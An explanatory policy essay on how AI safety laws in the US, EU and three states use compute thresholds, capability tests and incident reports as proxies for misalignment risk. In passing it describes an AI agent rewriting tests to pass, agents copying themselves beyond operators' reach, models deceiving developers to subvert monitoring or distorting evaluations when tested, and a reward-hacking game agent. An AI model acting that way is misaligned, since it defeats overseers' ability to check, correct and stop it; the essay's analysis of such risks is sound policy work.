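# Measurable proxies in AI regulation: compute thresholds, capability tests and incident reports as stand-ins for misalignment risk

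## What do AI safety laws measure, and how does that relate to misalignment?

Since 2023, the United States federal government, the European Union and three American states have adopted rules for the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence models. The rules target rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or a developer losing control of its model. Officials cannot observe these harms before they happen, so the rules attach duties to things officials can count or check: the amount of computation used to train a model, its results on tests of dangerous abilities, and the incidents its developer reports. Each of these is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the risk of harm.

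Speed limits also use a proxy, since the concern is dangerous driving and police measure speed. Lawyers would call a limit over-inclusive when it catches a careful driver on an empty motorway at night, and under-inclusive when it misses a drunk driver who stays within it. Both errors occur in AI law, and they are hardest to judge when the danger is misalignment.

### The basic terms

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. For example, an AI coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. An engineer can correct this in an afternoon. The worry is that a far more capable system with wider access could also pursue unintended aims, and might hide that it was doing so.

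Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent might copy itself to computers its operators cannot reach and keep running after they shut down the original. Misalignment can cause loss of control, but it can also happen without misalignment. A firm might hand so much of its work to a system that it could not switch the system off without ceasing to operate.

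*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of ways to test AI systems, distinguishes capabilities, which are what a model can do when testers push it to the limit, from propensities, which are the tendencies it shows by default. For example, a model may be able to break into a company's network when testers give it tools, hints and a hundred attempts. Whether it would do so unasked, during an ordinary task that a break-in would shorten, is a question of propensity. One successful attempt is enough to show the capability, but a hundred runs without an unprompted break-in are much weaker evidence that the model lacks the propensity, because the next situation may differ from all of them.

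Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. The thresholds in law are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOPs. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take just under twelve days to perform 10^25 operations and a little under four months to perform 10^26. The New York and Illinois laws also count what a developer does to a model after the first training run, so a model with 8 × 10^25 operations in that run and 3 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning (training by reward) has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and exceeds the 10^26 threshold. These laws call a general-purpose model above 10^26 a "frontier model". In looser usage the phrase means one of the most capable models of its time, and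 a model can fit one definition but not the other.

### Five instruments

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but Illinois adopted the same threshold in 2026, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes.

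The EU's AI Act is binding law, but most of the detail about testing is in the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies it, in the safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Companies may show compliance with the Act by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The three state laws are similar. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025), and the legislature then rewrote it to resemble California's law. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* dates the amendment to 27 March 2026. Illinois followed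 in July with SB 315, the first of the three to require independent audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

| Instrument | Date | Status in late 2026 | Trigger | What must be tested | What must be reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Rescinded January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | No set test | Training activity, security measures and results of red-team tests (staged attacks on a model) |
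| EU AI Act, with Code of Practice | Act 2024; Code July 2025 | Duties apply since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026; Code voluntary | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Under the Code: each systemic risk, always including weapons, cyber offence, manipulation and loss of control | Notification to the Commission; serious incidents; under the Code, a report on each model before release |
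| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500m revenue | Catastrophic risk, under the developer's own framework | Framework; transparency reports; critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; amended March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As California | Dangerous capabilities, against the developer's own thresholds | As California, but incidents within 72 hours |
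| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and yearly audit from 2028 | As California | As New York | As New York, plus audit findings |

### From compute to harm

Every proxy in the table depends on the same chain of reasoning. Compute suggests capability because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Capability, combined with propensity and opportunity, produces harm. Opportunity means the access, permissions and lack of supervision that would let a system act; the Code's nearest word is "affordances".

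The second step can be written as a rough product. For one kind of harmful act, the expected number of successes is n × r × s, where n is the number of tasks that offer an opportunity, r is the rate at which the model attempts the act (its propensity), and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds (its capability). Suppose two models were trained with the same compute, and both succeed in half their attempts when testers push them to try. Each then handles a million tasks that offer the opportunity. If one attempts the act once in a million tasks and the other once in a thousand, the expected number of successes is 0.5 for the first and 500 for the second, even though their compute and test scores were identical on the day of release.

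The product is a simplification, since r changes with circumstances and may also change with capability. It also describes misalignment better than misuse. When a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, the intention comes from the criminal, and the model's own tendencies matter mostly in whether it refuses. A capability score therefore captures more of the risk from misuse than of the risk from misalignment.

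The compute threshold concerns the start of the chain, where European law itself infers capability from compute. *Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which place it in the class "with systemic risk" and under heavier duties. Compute serves only as evidence of capability here, so a company can contest the classification with evidence about what its model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). In New York and Illinois, compute is part of the definition of a frontier model, and neither statute gives a developer a way to argue that a model over the threshold is too weak to matter.

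Capability tests, which specialists call dangerous capability evaluations, check whether a model could do something that would enable severe harm, such as correcting the mistakes of an amateur trying to grow a pathogen. Unlike compute thresholds, they examine the model itself, but they understate what it can do if testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means drawing out its best performance. Signatories of the Code must use elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing, according to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Deception matters here because a capability score is sound only if the model performed as well as it could, so relying on the score already involves an assumption about the model's propensities.

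Incident reports usually describe events in which capability, propensity and opportunity have already combined. They are the only one of the three proxies that reflects propensity, and they do so imprecisely. For example, a report that an agent broke into a server does not show whether the agent has a strong tendency to do such things but rarely gets the chance, or has a weak tendency but constantly gets the chance.

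Compute thresholds, capability tests and incident reports don't measure a model's propensities directly, and the laws come close in only two places. One is a clause in the New York and Illinois definitions of a reportable incident, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. It records the deception only after it happens, and only if someone catches it. The other is the EU's Code of Practice, whose appendix on sources of risk lists "misalignment with human intent" among a model's propensities, as BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes. Signatories must evaluate "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" leaves room to omit propensities. Samwald and colleagues require the risk tiers by which a company judges its model to be measurable and based on capabilities. They say the tiers "may additionally" take in propensities,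 so a European provider can include a measure of misalignment but doesn't have to.

The state laws explicitly address models that evade control. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois text define a catastrophic risk as one of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of several things, including evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must also describe how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will circumvent oversight. The figures in the definition measure the size of the damage, and neither statute sets a figure for a model's tendency to evade control.

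### Three jobs for a number

Numbers do different work in different parts of these laws, and an objection that is fatal to one use may hardly touch another.

AI safety laws use some numbers to determine which companies they cover. In New York and Illinois, training a model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, and revenue above $500 million in the previous year makes it a large one. With each new model, a smaller frontier developer must publish facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large one must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and keep a public framework for managing that risk. Both must report critical safety incidents, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and New York's law impose civil penalties for failing to do so only on large developers. Revenue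 doesn't measure anything about a model, but it is suitable for deciding coverage because a number used for that purpose needs above all to be easy to check and hard to dispute. An error can give a company unnecessary paperwork or leave one that should be covered with no duties under the law. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

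Capability tests are used to decide whether a model is acceptable, which is a more serious decision than whether a law covers it. Under the Code, a signatory defines its own tiers for each major risk, adds a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation, and goes ahead with the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The state laws leave more to the company, since they name no test and set no pass mark. A large developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capability and faces a penalty if it fails to comply with its own framework. In New York and Illinois, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Wrongly judging a model acceptable can put a dangerous model on the market with a reassuring test score, so a measure that is good enough to decide coverage may be unfit to decide acceptability. None of the five instruments treats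 low compute as proof that a model is safe.

The third measure, incident reporting, records what went wrong. Pozza, Scott and White, of the law firm Wiley, note that the reporting deadline is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. In Europe it can be as short as two days when a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. New York's oversight office must produce anonymised, aggregated information on incidents every year from January 2028, and the Illinois authorities must do so from January 2029. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* interprets the Californian statute as an attempt to build the evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development in the meantime. An incomplete record can still serve that purpose if its readers know how it was compiled. A year with no reported incidents may mean that no model misbehaved, that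 nobody noticed, or that the harm fell short of the legal definition.

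## Why do governments prefer numbers to arguments about danger?

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that companies below its thresholds might one day develop dangerous models, but they adopted the thresholds anyway. Governments made similar choices about forests, rivers and taxes long before AI. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that officials must simplify a thing before they can administer it. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers when other people distrust their judgment. Both accounts explain much of AI law, but there are also simpler, competing explanations.

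### Legibility

Scott used the word "legibility" for the simplified, standard form in which a state can see something that its officials don't know at first hand. Surnames, for example, let a tax collector from the capital identify a man whose neighbours would know him without one. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott described customary names as precise enough for the people of one place. State naming serves officials from outside, who need one system that works in many places.

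His best-known case is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a predictable income from timber. Foresters measured sample plots, sorted the trees into size classes and calculated how much wood a standard tree of each class would yield. An official could then estimate the value of a whole forest from a count and a table. The tables covered saleable timber but not the grazing, firewood and medicinal plants that villagers got from the same woods.

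Foresters then planted forests to suit the tables, with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, all the same age. The first generation grew very well, largely because it lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Later generations grew worse, and storms and pests did more damage among identical trees. Scott quoted a German forester's estimate that output fell by 20 to 30 per cent after two or three generations of pure spruce. The tables had left out plants and animals that helped the trees grow.

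*Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures* (Jönsson, 2024) reports that foresters warned of disease and exhausted soil in German plantations as early as the 1880s. Its main subject is Henrik Hesselman, who became director of Sweden's state institute for forestry research. Hesselman wanted higher yields and helped to create a forest inventory, yet in 1922 he attacked plantations of trees standing "like soldiers in straight lines" and argued that mixed forests kept the soil more fertile. Officials can evidently count trees without planting them in rows, and the damage Scott describes came from remaking the forest to fit the count.

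Being invisible to the state can also harm people. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010), gave the example of Anoup, a tenant of the great landowner Flavius Apion in the time of the emperor Justinian. Apion's armed retainers beat tenants who displeased him. Justinian disapproved of such private power but could do little about it, since Apion also headed his bureaucracy. Because Anoup was illegible to the emperor but not to his landlord, he was at the landlord's mercy.

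Dean Ball, an American policy writer, applied Scott's idea of legibility to AI in April 2024. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he described a federal government "caught off guard" by the arrival of generative AI, and policymakers who used training compute to make the technology legible so they could watch the more powerful models and leave the rest alone. Like Scott, Ball treats legibility as neither good nor bad. He objects to compute as the measure because it is a cost. American law regulates banks differently according to the capital they hold, but banks generally want to grow anyway. AI developers already want to get the same result from less compute, and a threshold gives them one more reason to do so.

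In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues for legibility. She points out that researchers can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it against published science. They cannot do this with the most advanced AI models, which companies build in secret and do not fully understand themselves. In 2023, she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models with a national registry. Developers would disclose the compute and data used, the model's size, the tests they had run, and what they knew of its capabilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential, and registration would not require the model to meet any standard.

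Hadfield and her co-authors suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose it because the government lacked knowledge of models above that level, and did not claim that danger began there. For their purpose, a number that measures risk poorly can still be a good way to decide which companies must explain themselves. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was in the registry, so the government could halt its deployment by suspending its registration.

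The design of the form matters a great deal in such a scheme. Canada published a register of its own government's AI systems in November 2025, and Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries. They found plenty of technical description but little about the discretion staff exercised, the training they needed or how they handled uncertain results. That register covers software used by civil servants, which is much less risky than frontier models, but a model registry could repeat the fault. If its form asked about compute but not unprompted deception, officials would get an exact compute figure and no information about deception. Hadfield's list is broader because it includes what the developer knows about a model's risks, although a developer that has not looked for misalignment could truthfully report knowing of none.

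Governments are even less likely to take up arguments against building a system at all. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied 22 documents about three American public-sector AI projects, including a police surveillance programme in Detroit. They argue that agencies recorded the kinds of public comment that fitted their categories, such as attendance counts and coded feedback, and filtered out demands not to deploy the system. Their close reading of official texts is good evidence of what agencies wrote down, but much weaker evidence of what officials thought. It suggests how an agency can consult its critics at length and still keep no usable record of their main objection.

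### Numbers as a defence

Scott's account explains why a state wants a simplified picture, but not why officials who already know a subject well would let a formula decide for them, which was Porter's question. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, calls quantification a "technology of distance", meaning a way to convince people who don't know or trust one another. In his view, strict numerical rules are usually a mark of weakness, adopted by experts whom outsiders can attack, while experts with secure standing use their judgment.

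His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. Congressmen on the committees that oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and seldom looked closely at its figures. A 1936 law then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. Electricity companies, which disliked public power, and railroads, which disliked canals, sent representatives to the hearings. They made the Corps explain how it had sampled freight traffic, what interest rate it had assumed and how it had calculated savings. They rarely won, but the Corps could no longer simply assert that a project was worthwhile.

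The Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits was to decide which agency got the job. Each agency calculated benefits by its own method, and the results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Officials concluded they needed uniform methods, and they increasingly brought in academic economists to apply them. The engineers gave up some freedom of judgment in exchange for a procedure that rivals found harder to attack.

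None of this removed judgment from the process. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the Corps's cost-benefit work as a delicate mixture of the objective and the subjective, since the Corps had to look impartial and also keep Congress content. Porter writes that routine calculation conceals many acts of judgment. The sociologist Nikolas Rose observes in *Governing by Numbers* that numbers appear to take the politics out of political decisions because they seem to work automatically. With compute thresholds, the political decision was the choice of 10^26 over 10^25, and an official who later applies the figure doesn't have to defend it.

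Porter's account closely fits the coverage rules in AI law. If a statute forbade companies to train models likely to escape human control, a company's scientists would know its model far better than the official enforcing the statute. Outside experts could not settle the matter either, because, as Hadfield notes, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, believe AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the third, Yann LeCun, thinks the idea is ridiculous. "Whom are governments to believe?" she asks. An official who says that a model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train can consult the company's records instead of deciding which experts to believe.

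The account does not fit the rules on acceptability well. Porter suggests defining an elite as the people whom society allows to use discretion in matters of public interest. By that definition, American accountants lost elite status when regulators held them to standard figures in the 1930s, while AI developers still have it, because the state laws let the large ones set their own thresholds for dangerous capability. If opponents had challenged the companies' judgment as persistently as the railroads and rival agencies challenged the Corps's, the laws would probably contain a fixed pass mark. They may lack one because nobody had a credible one to propose.

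Legislators can instead require audits. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors tend to check an organisation's systems of control and seldom examine the work itself, and that organisations then rearrange themselves to be easy to audit. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are open to the same criticism. An auditor who confirms that a company followed its own safety framework learns about the company's procedures but may learn very little about how its model behaves.

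### When a crude rule beats good judgment

Crude numbers can be defended even when officials are trusted and strong. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer did so in 1991 with the example of a road sign. "Speed Limit 55" forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, while "drive safely" states the aim exactly. The speed limit can still be the better rule, because drivers know in advance what it requires, police can enforce it consistently, and nobody has to argue at the roadside about what counts as safe.

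The case for a crude rule depends on how well people would judge without it. Suppose that 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a compute threshold catches 8 of them along with 12 harmless ones. Officials who judged each model and were right 80 per cent of the time would also catch 8 dangerous models, but they would wrongly catch 18 harmless ones, so the threshold would be better. If they were right 90 per cent of the time, they would catch 9 dangerous models and only 9 harmless ones, and the threshold would be worse. For misalignment, nobody knows the error rate of the threshold or of the officials.

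A rule can also start as a tolerable approximation and become a poor one. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule whose proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose, an idea it takes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points as a proxy for winning, assuming that it would have to race well to score. The agent instead drove in tight circles, collecting the same bonuses over and over while crashing and sometimes catching fire. Legislators who write an imperfect proxy into a statute can fail in much the same way.

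The proxies governments choose can cover too little or too much. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 imposed royalties on digital recording equipment, but its definitions left out music stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the Act didn't cover the device, and the law was obsolete within six years. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when its definition of a self-driving car included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another. The misspecification article predicts that compute thresholds will make both errors at once, as computing gets cheaper and developers get more out of each operation. It cites as a warning the American controls on supercomputer exports, whose limit officials repeatedly had to raise.

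Two principles from the 1970s describe what happens when people respond to a measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities put pressure on it to control something. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it invites corruption and distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law can apply without any dishonesty. A developer that finds a way to train an equally capable model with less compute weakens the link between compute and capability, even if it has never heard of the threshold, and a regulator who attaches duties to compute strengthens the incentive to find such methods. Campbell's law describes something worse, such as a company that trains a model to do well on the required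 safety tests and so makes the tests less informative for everyone, including itself.

In a 1998 article, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens described commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into amounts of one thing. Commensuration makes comparison possible, but it pushes whatever is hard to convert out of the discussion. Counting training operations puts every AI model on a single scale, so two models with equal totals look alike to an official, even if one learned mostly by predicting text and the other through long training by reward. These kinds of training may have given the models quite different tendencies.

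### Rival explanations

Governments might have chosen numbers for reasons other than those Scott and Porter give. The explanations overlap but lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Duties to disclose come before duties to meet a standard | Bans or pass marks with no reporting |
| Distrust of officials' judgment | Numbers where officials face well-informed opponents | Wide official discretion in an equally contested field |
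| Limited technical knowledge | Officials drop crude numbers as they gain expertise | The same numbers survive after governments hire experts |
| Sparing small firms | A line based on money or size | A compute line kept beside a revenue line |
| Legal certainty | Fixed lines that a firm can check in advance | Vague standards, or a right to contest the number |
| Copying | The same figures in places with different needs | Different figures, or fresh reasons for the same one |

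Officials' limited knowledge is a good explanation for why governments chose numbers in 2023, when they had to act quickly on a technology that had surprised them. Several governments have since set up institutes to study and test advanced models. Yet in 2026 New York and Illinois wrote into law the same threshold of 10^26 operations that President Biden's order had used before those institutes had done much work, so officials' ignorance can't be the whole reason. It may matter more that developers don't know how to measure a model's hidden aims either. Governments can hire people who understand training compute, but they can't hire experts in measuring hidden aims if there are none.

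The wish to spare small firms explains the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws. It explains the compute threshold less well, because a legislature that cared only about company size could have used revenue alone. But a revenue threshold alone would have covered large retailers that train small models, so legislators had a reason to use both. It's also possible to want a size threshold without wishing to protect small firms. Hadfield's proposal began with one, although she wanted light disclosure from large and small developers alike.

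Legal certainty explains why New York and Illinois let a developer tell whether the law covers it by adding up its computing operations and checking its accounts. The EU gave up some of that certainty by letting companies contest their classification and letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. Legal certainty also doesn't explain the rules on acceptable risk, which require companies to write their own frameworks, although a company worried about compliance would have preferred a pass mark.

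The evidence for copying is strongest within the United States, where the three states share a figure with the rescinded federal order and New York's legislature rewrote its law to resemble California's. The European figure is ten times lower, so Europe borrowed at most the method. Copying can't explain why anyone chose compute in the first place. It may also be a form of the defence that Porter described, because a legislator who adopts a neighbour's number has a ready answer when an opponent asks where it came from.

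Committee records and drafts could further separate some of these explanations. They would show whether legislators considered and rejected other measures, whether companies asked for a fixed line, and whether limits on official discretion followed attacks on it, as they did with the Corps. Later amendments will also provide evidence. If legislators with expert advisers replace 10^26 with those advisers' judgment, they probably chose the number mainly because they lacked knowledge. If they replace it with another number, distrust and the desire for legal certainty become more likely explanations. If they leave it alone while models trained with much less compute reach the same abilities, the most likely reasons are habit and copying.

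## How did compute thresholds, tests and incident reports get into law?

Lawmakers left a fairly good record of how they chose these measures, but not always of why. The record is most complete for California, which passed two AI safety bills in two years, and least complete for the 2023 executive order and New York's last round of amendments.

### The first compute lines

In 2023, people who wanted oversight of advanced AI worried a great deal that developers could not reliably predict what a larger model would be able to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives arithmetic as an example. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on sums, and performance jumped once training passed about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think progress in such cases is steady and only looks sudden because the tests give no credit for nearly right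 answers. Markus Anderljung and others, whom the article quotes, reply that exact answers are what matter in mathematics.

A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and others can check the figure afterwards. A law that waited for test results would act only after training, when a dangerous model might already exist. Large amounts of compute also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold would exempt universities and small companies. Scholars and AI companies both supported compute thresholds, and the article recommends them only as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny. The registry that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed in 2023, with a threshold just above GPT-4, was a mild version of the idea.

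President Biden's Executive Order 14110 put a compute threshold into effect that October. The order defined the models of concern partly by three dangers: helping amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last of these describes a misaligned model quite closely. But the duty to report depended on training compute, and applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

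The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a small specialised model can be dangerous in that field. Drafters could set a separate threshold for biology because the training data identifies such a model. They had no comparable way to identify a model likely to deceive its developers, so those models came under the general threshold. The order gave no reason for either number and presented both as temporary, to apply until the Commerce Department set its own.

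European negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 and explained more of their reasoning in the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. The risks they listed there included "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. They described training compute as one relevant approximation of a model's capabilities and expected the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improved. The Commission said the threshold caught the most advanced models then available, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose capabilities nobody yet understood well. Hadfield and her co-authors had given much the same reason for their threshold.

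The Act also lets the Commission designate a model based on the size of the model and its training data, the cost and energy of training, results on capability tests, and the number of users, with 10,000 registered business users as one marker. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, pointed to these measures as an example of flexibility. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a model that the measures miss. The measures cover size, ability and reach, but not alignment with human intent, which the drafters had raised in the recitals. The scientists could presumably bring it up.

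### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. An early version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, listed "hazardous capabilities" that the bill was meant to guard against. These included weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, and a model that does damage on that scale by acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a person. The drafters kept the scenario of a system acting on its own but set a dollar threshold for the harm.

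The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (West Hawaii Today, 2024) reported that Wiener defended the cost test as a way to exempt most smaller start-ups. He pointed out that companies modifying an existing model would have to spend $10 million before the bill applied to them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the cost test in answer to critics who called the bill onerous, and stressed that only new legislation could change the $100 million figure. The bill therefore used compute as a proxy for capability and the cost test to reassure small companies.

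Besides its numerical thresholds, SB 1047 would have required developers to test models before release and keep the ability to shut them down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which somebody would have had to judge for each model. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance on preventing such risks and updated the bill's scope by regulation.

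Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and objected to its choice of proxy in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that the debate was about whether to regulate according to the cost and number of computations, or to evaluate a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors". He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it would impose strict standards on a large model doing the most basic tasks.

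Newsom said the bill should have considered whether a system works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. This proxy infers danger from the setting in which people use a model. It works well for a program that screens job applicants, because the harm depends on the program's task. It is less suited to loss of control, because the model most likely to escape oversight might be one that a developer uses only inside its own laboratory. A rule based on setting would miss that model unless it counted the laboratory as a high-risk environment. The current risks Newsom listed included deepfakes, privacy, critical infrastructure and jobs, but he did not mention a model evading its developer.

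He also asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and appointed academics to advise on them. The group's leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom Fortune (2024) described as a vocal opponent of SB 1047, and Cuéllar, who had helped to propose the registry.

### The advice on thresholds

The group published its final report in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote it with Li, Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes, accepted that thresholds are necessary and that they favour what can be measured, even when the risk can't be. They compared four kinds of threshold and took examples from older American and European law.

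| What the threshold measures | Example outside AI | The group's view for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its number of employees | Workplaces with ten or fewer employees need not keep some injury records | Generally undesirable, because small firms can build influential models |
| The cost of development, such as training compute | Factories need a permit above 100 or 250 tons of pollutant a year | Should not be used alone; compute may work best as a cheap first filter |
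| The model, such as its test results | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Promising, but nobody has settled which tests to trust |
| The impact, such as the number of users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face extra duties | Promising, but developers may not know how many people use their model |

They gave five objections to compute thresholds. Models that handle images or sound need very different amounts of compute from models that handle text. Algorithms improve so quickly that a threshold needs frequent updating. Compute also doesn't reflect how a developer distributes a model or how people use it. Developers were by then using more compute to run models, which lets a model work on a problem for longer, and a training total leaves this out. Finally, it was unclear how to count the compute behind a model that learns from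 another model's output.

Compute did well on the group's three practical criteria for any threshold. A developer can estimate it before training, methods of calculating it are fairly well established, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but their results aren't available until the model exists.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged misalignment in their introduction, citing growing evidence that models deceive strategically, exploit loopholes in their goals and detect when they are being tested. But when they discussed thresholds, they considered policies against two problems, misuse by malicious people and social harm from widespread use. They proposed no threshold for loss of control. Their point about detection suggests a reason, since a model that knows it is being tested could distort the results that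 such a threshold would depend on.

More than 60 people and organisations commented on a draft, and all who mentioned compute thresholds agreed they were seriously flawed. Some still considered the thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. The group strengthened its criticism in the final version.

### SB 53

The July 2025 draft of Wiener's next bill set only a compute threshold, covering any developer that had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for that month's hearing, *SB 53* (2025), proposed adding a revenue test of $100 million a year "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September the figure was $500 million. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), listed the increase among changes made "to address opposition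 concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other technology associations would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would regulate, supported it.

The compute figure was much less controversial. Wiener told the committee that it was "consistent with what we did with SB 1047", according to a transcript published by CalMatters. The July analysis noted that it was ten times the European figure and matched the earlier bill. These arguments relied on precedent, which was the federal order, and that order had given no reason for the figure. Both analyses also mistakenly described 10^26 as a number of operations per second, while the statute correctly counts total operations.

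Legislators also reduced officials' discretion. The July draft let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer by regulation from 2027. After opposition, the September version instead had the Department of Technology make yearly recommendations, which the legislature may ignore. This fits Porter's account of officials who give up judgment when critics attack it. The opponents got a more rigid definition, even though the governor's advisers had wanted a law whose metrics could be changed altogether.

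The capability tests in SB 53 came largely from company practice. The California group had suggested that companies' own safety frameworks, which set limits on dangerous capabilities, might become a basis for industry-wide agreement. The July amendments required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety plans and to disclose when a model exceeded them. In the final text, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators acknowledged that the major companies already published such frameworks voluntarily. They made the practice compulsory because some reports were inconsistent or insufficient, but they did not choose the tests themselves.

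Incident reporting came from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where governments collect reports of accidents and faults. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrow list of harms, because broad criteria elsewhere had produced so many trivial reports that useful ones were hard to find. The list became narrower between July and the enacted law, with one exception, and the September analysis described the narrowing as another response to opponents.

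| Incident | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control of the model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| The model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this | Always reportable | Reportable if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
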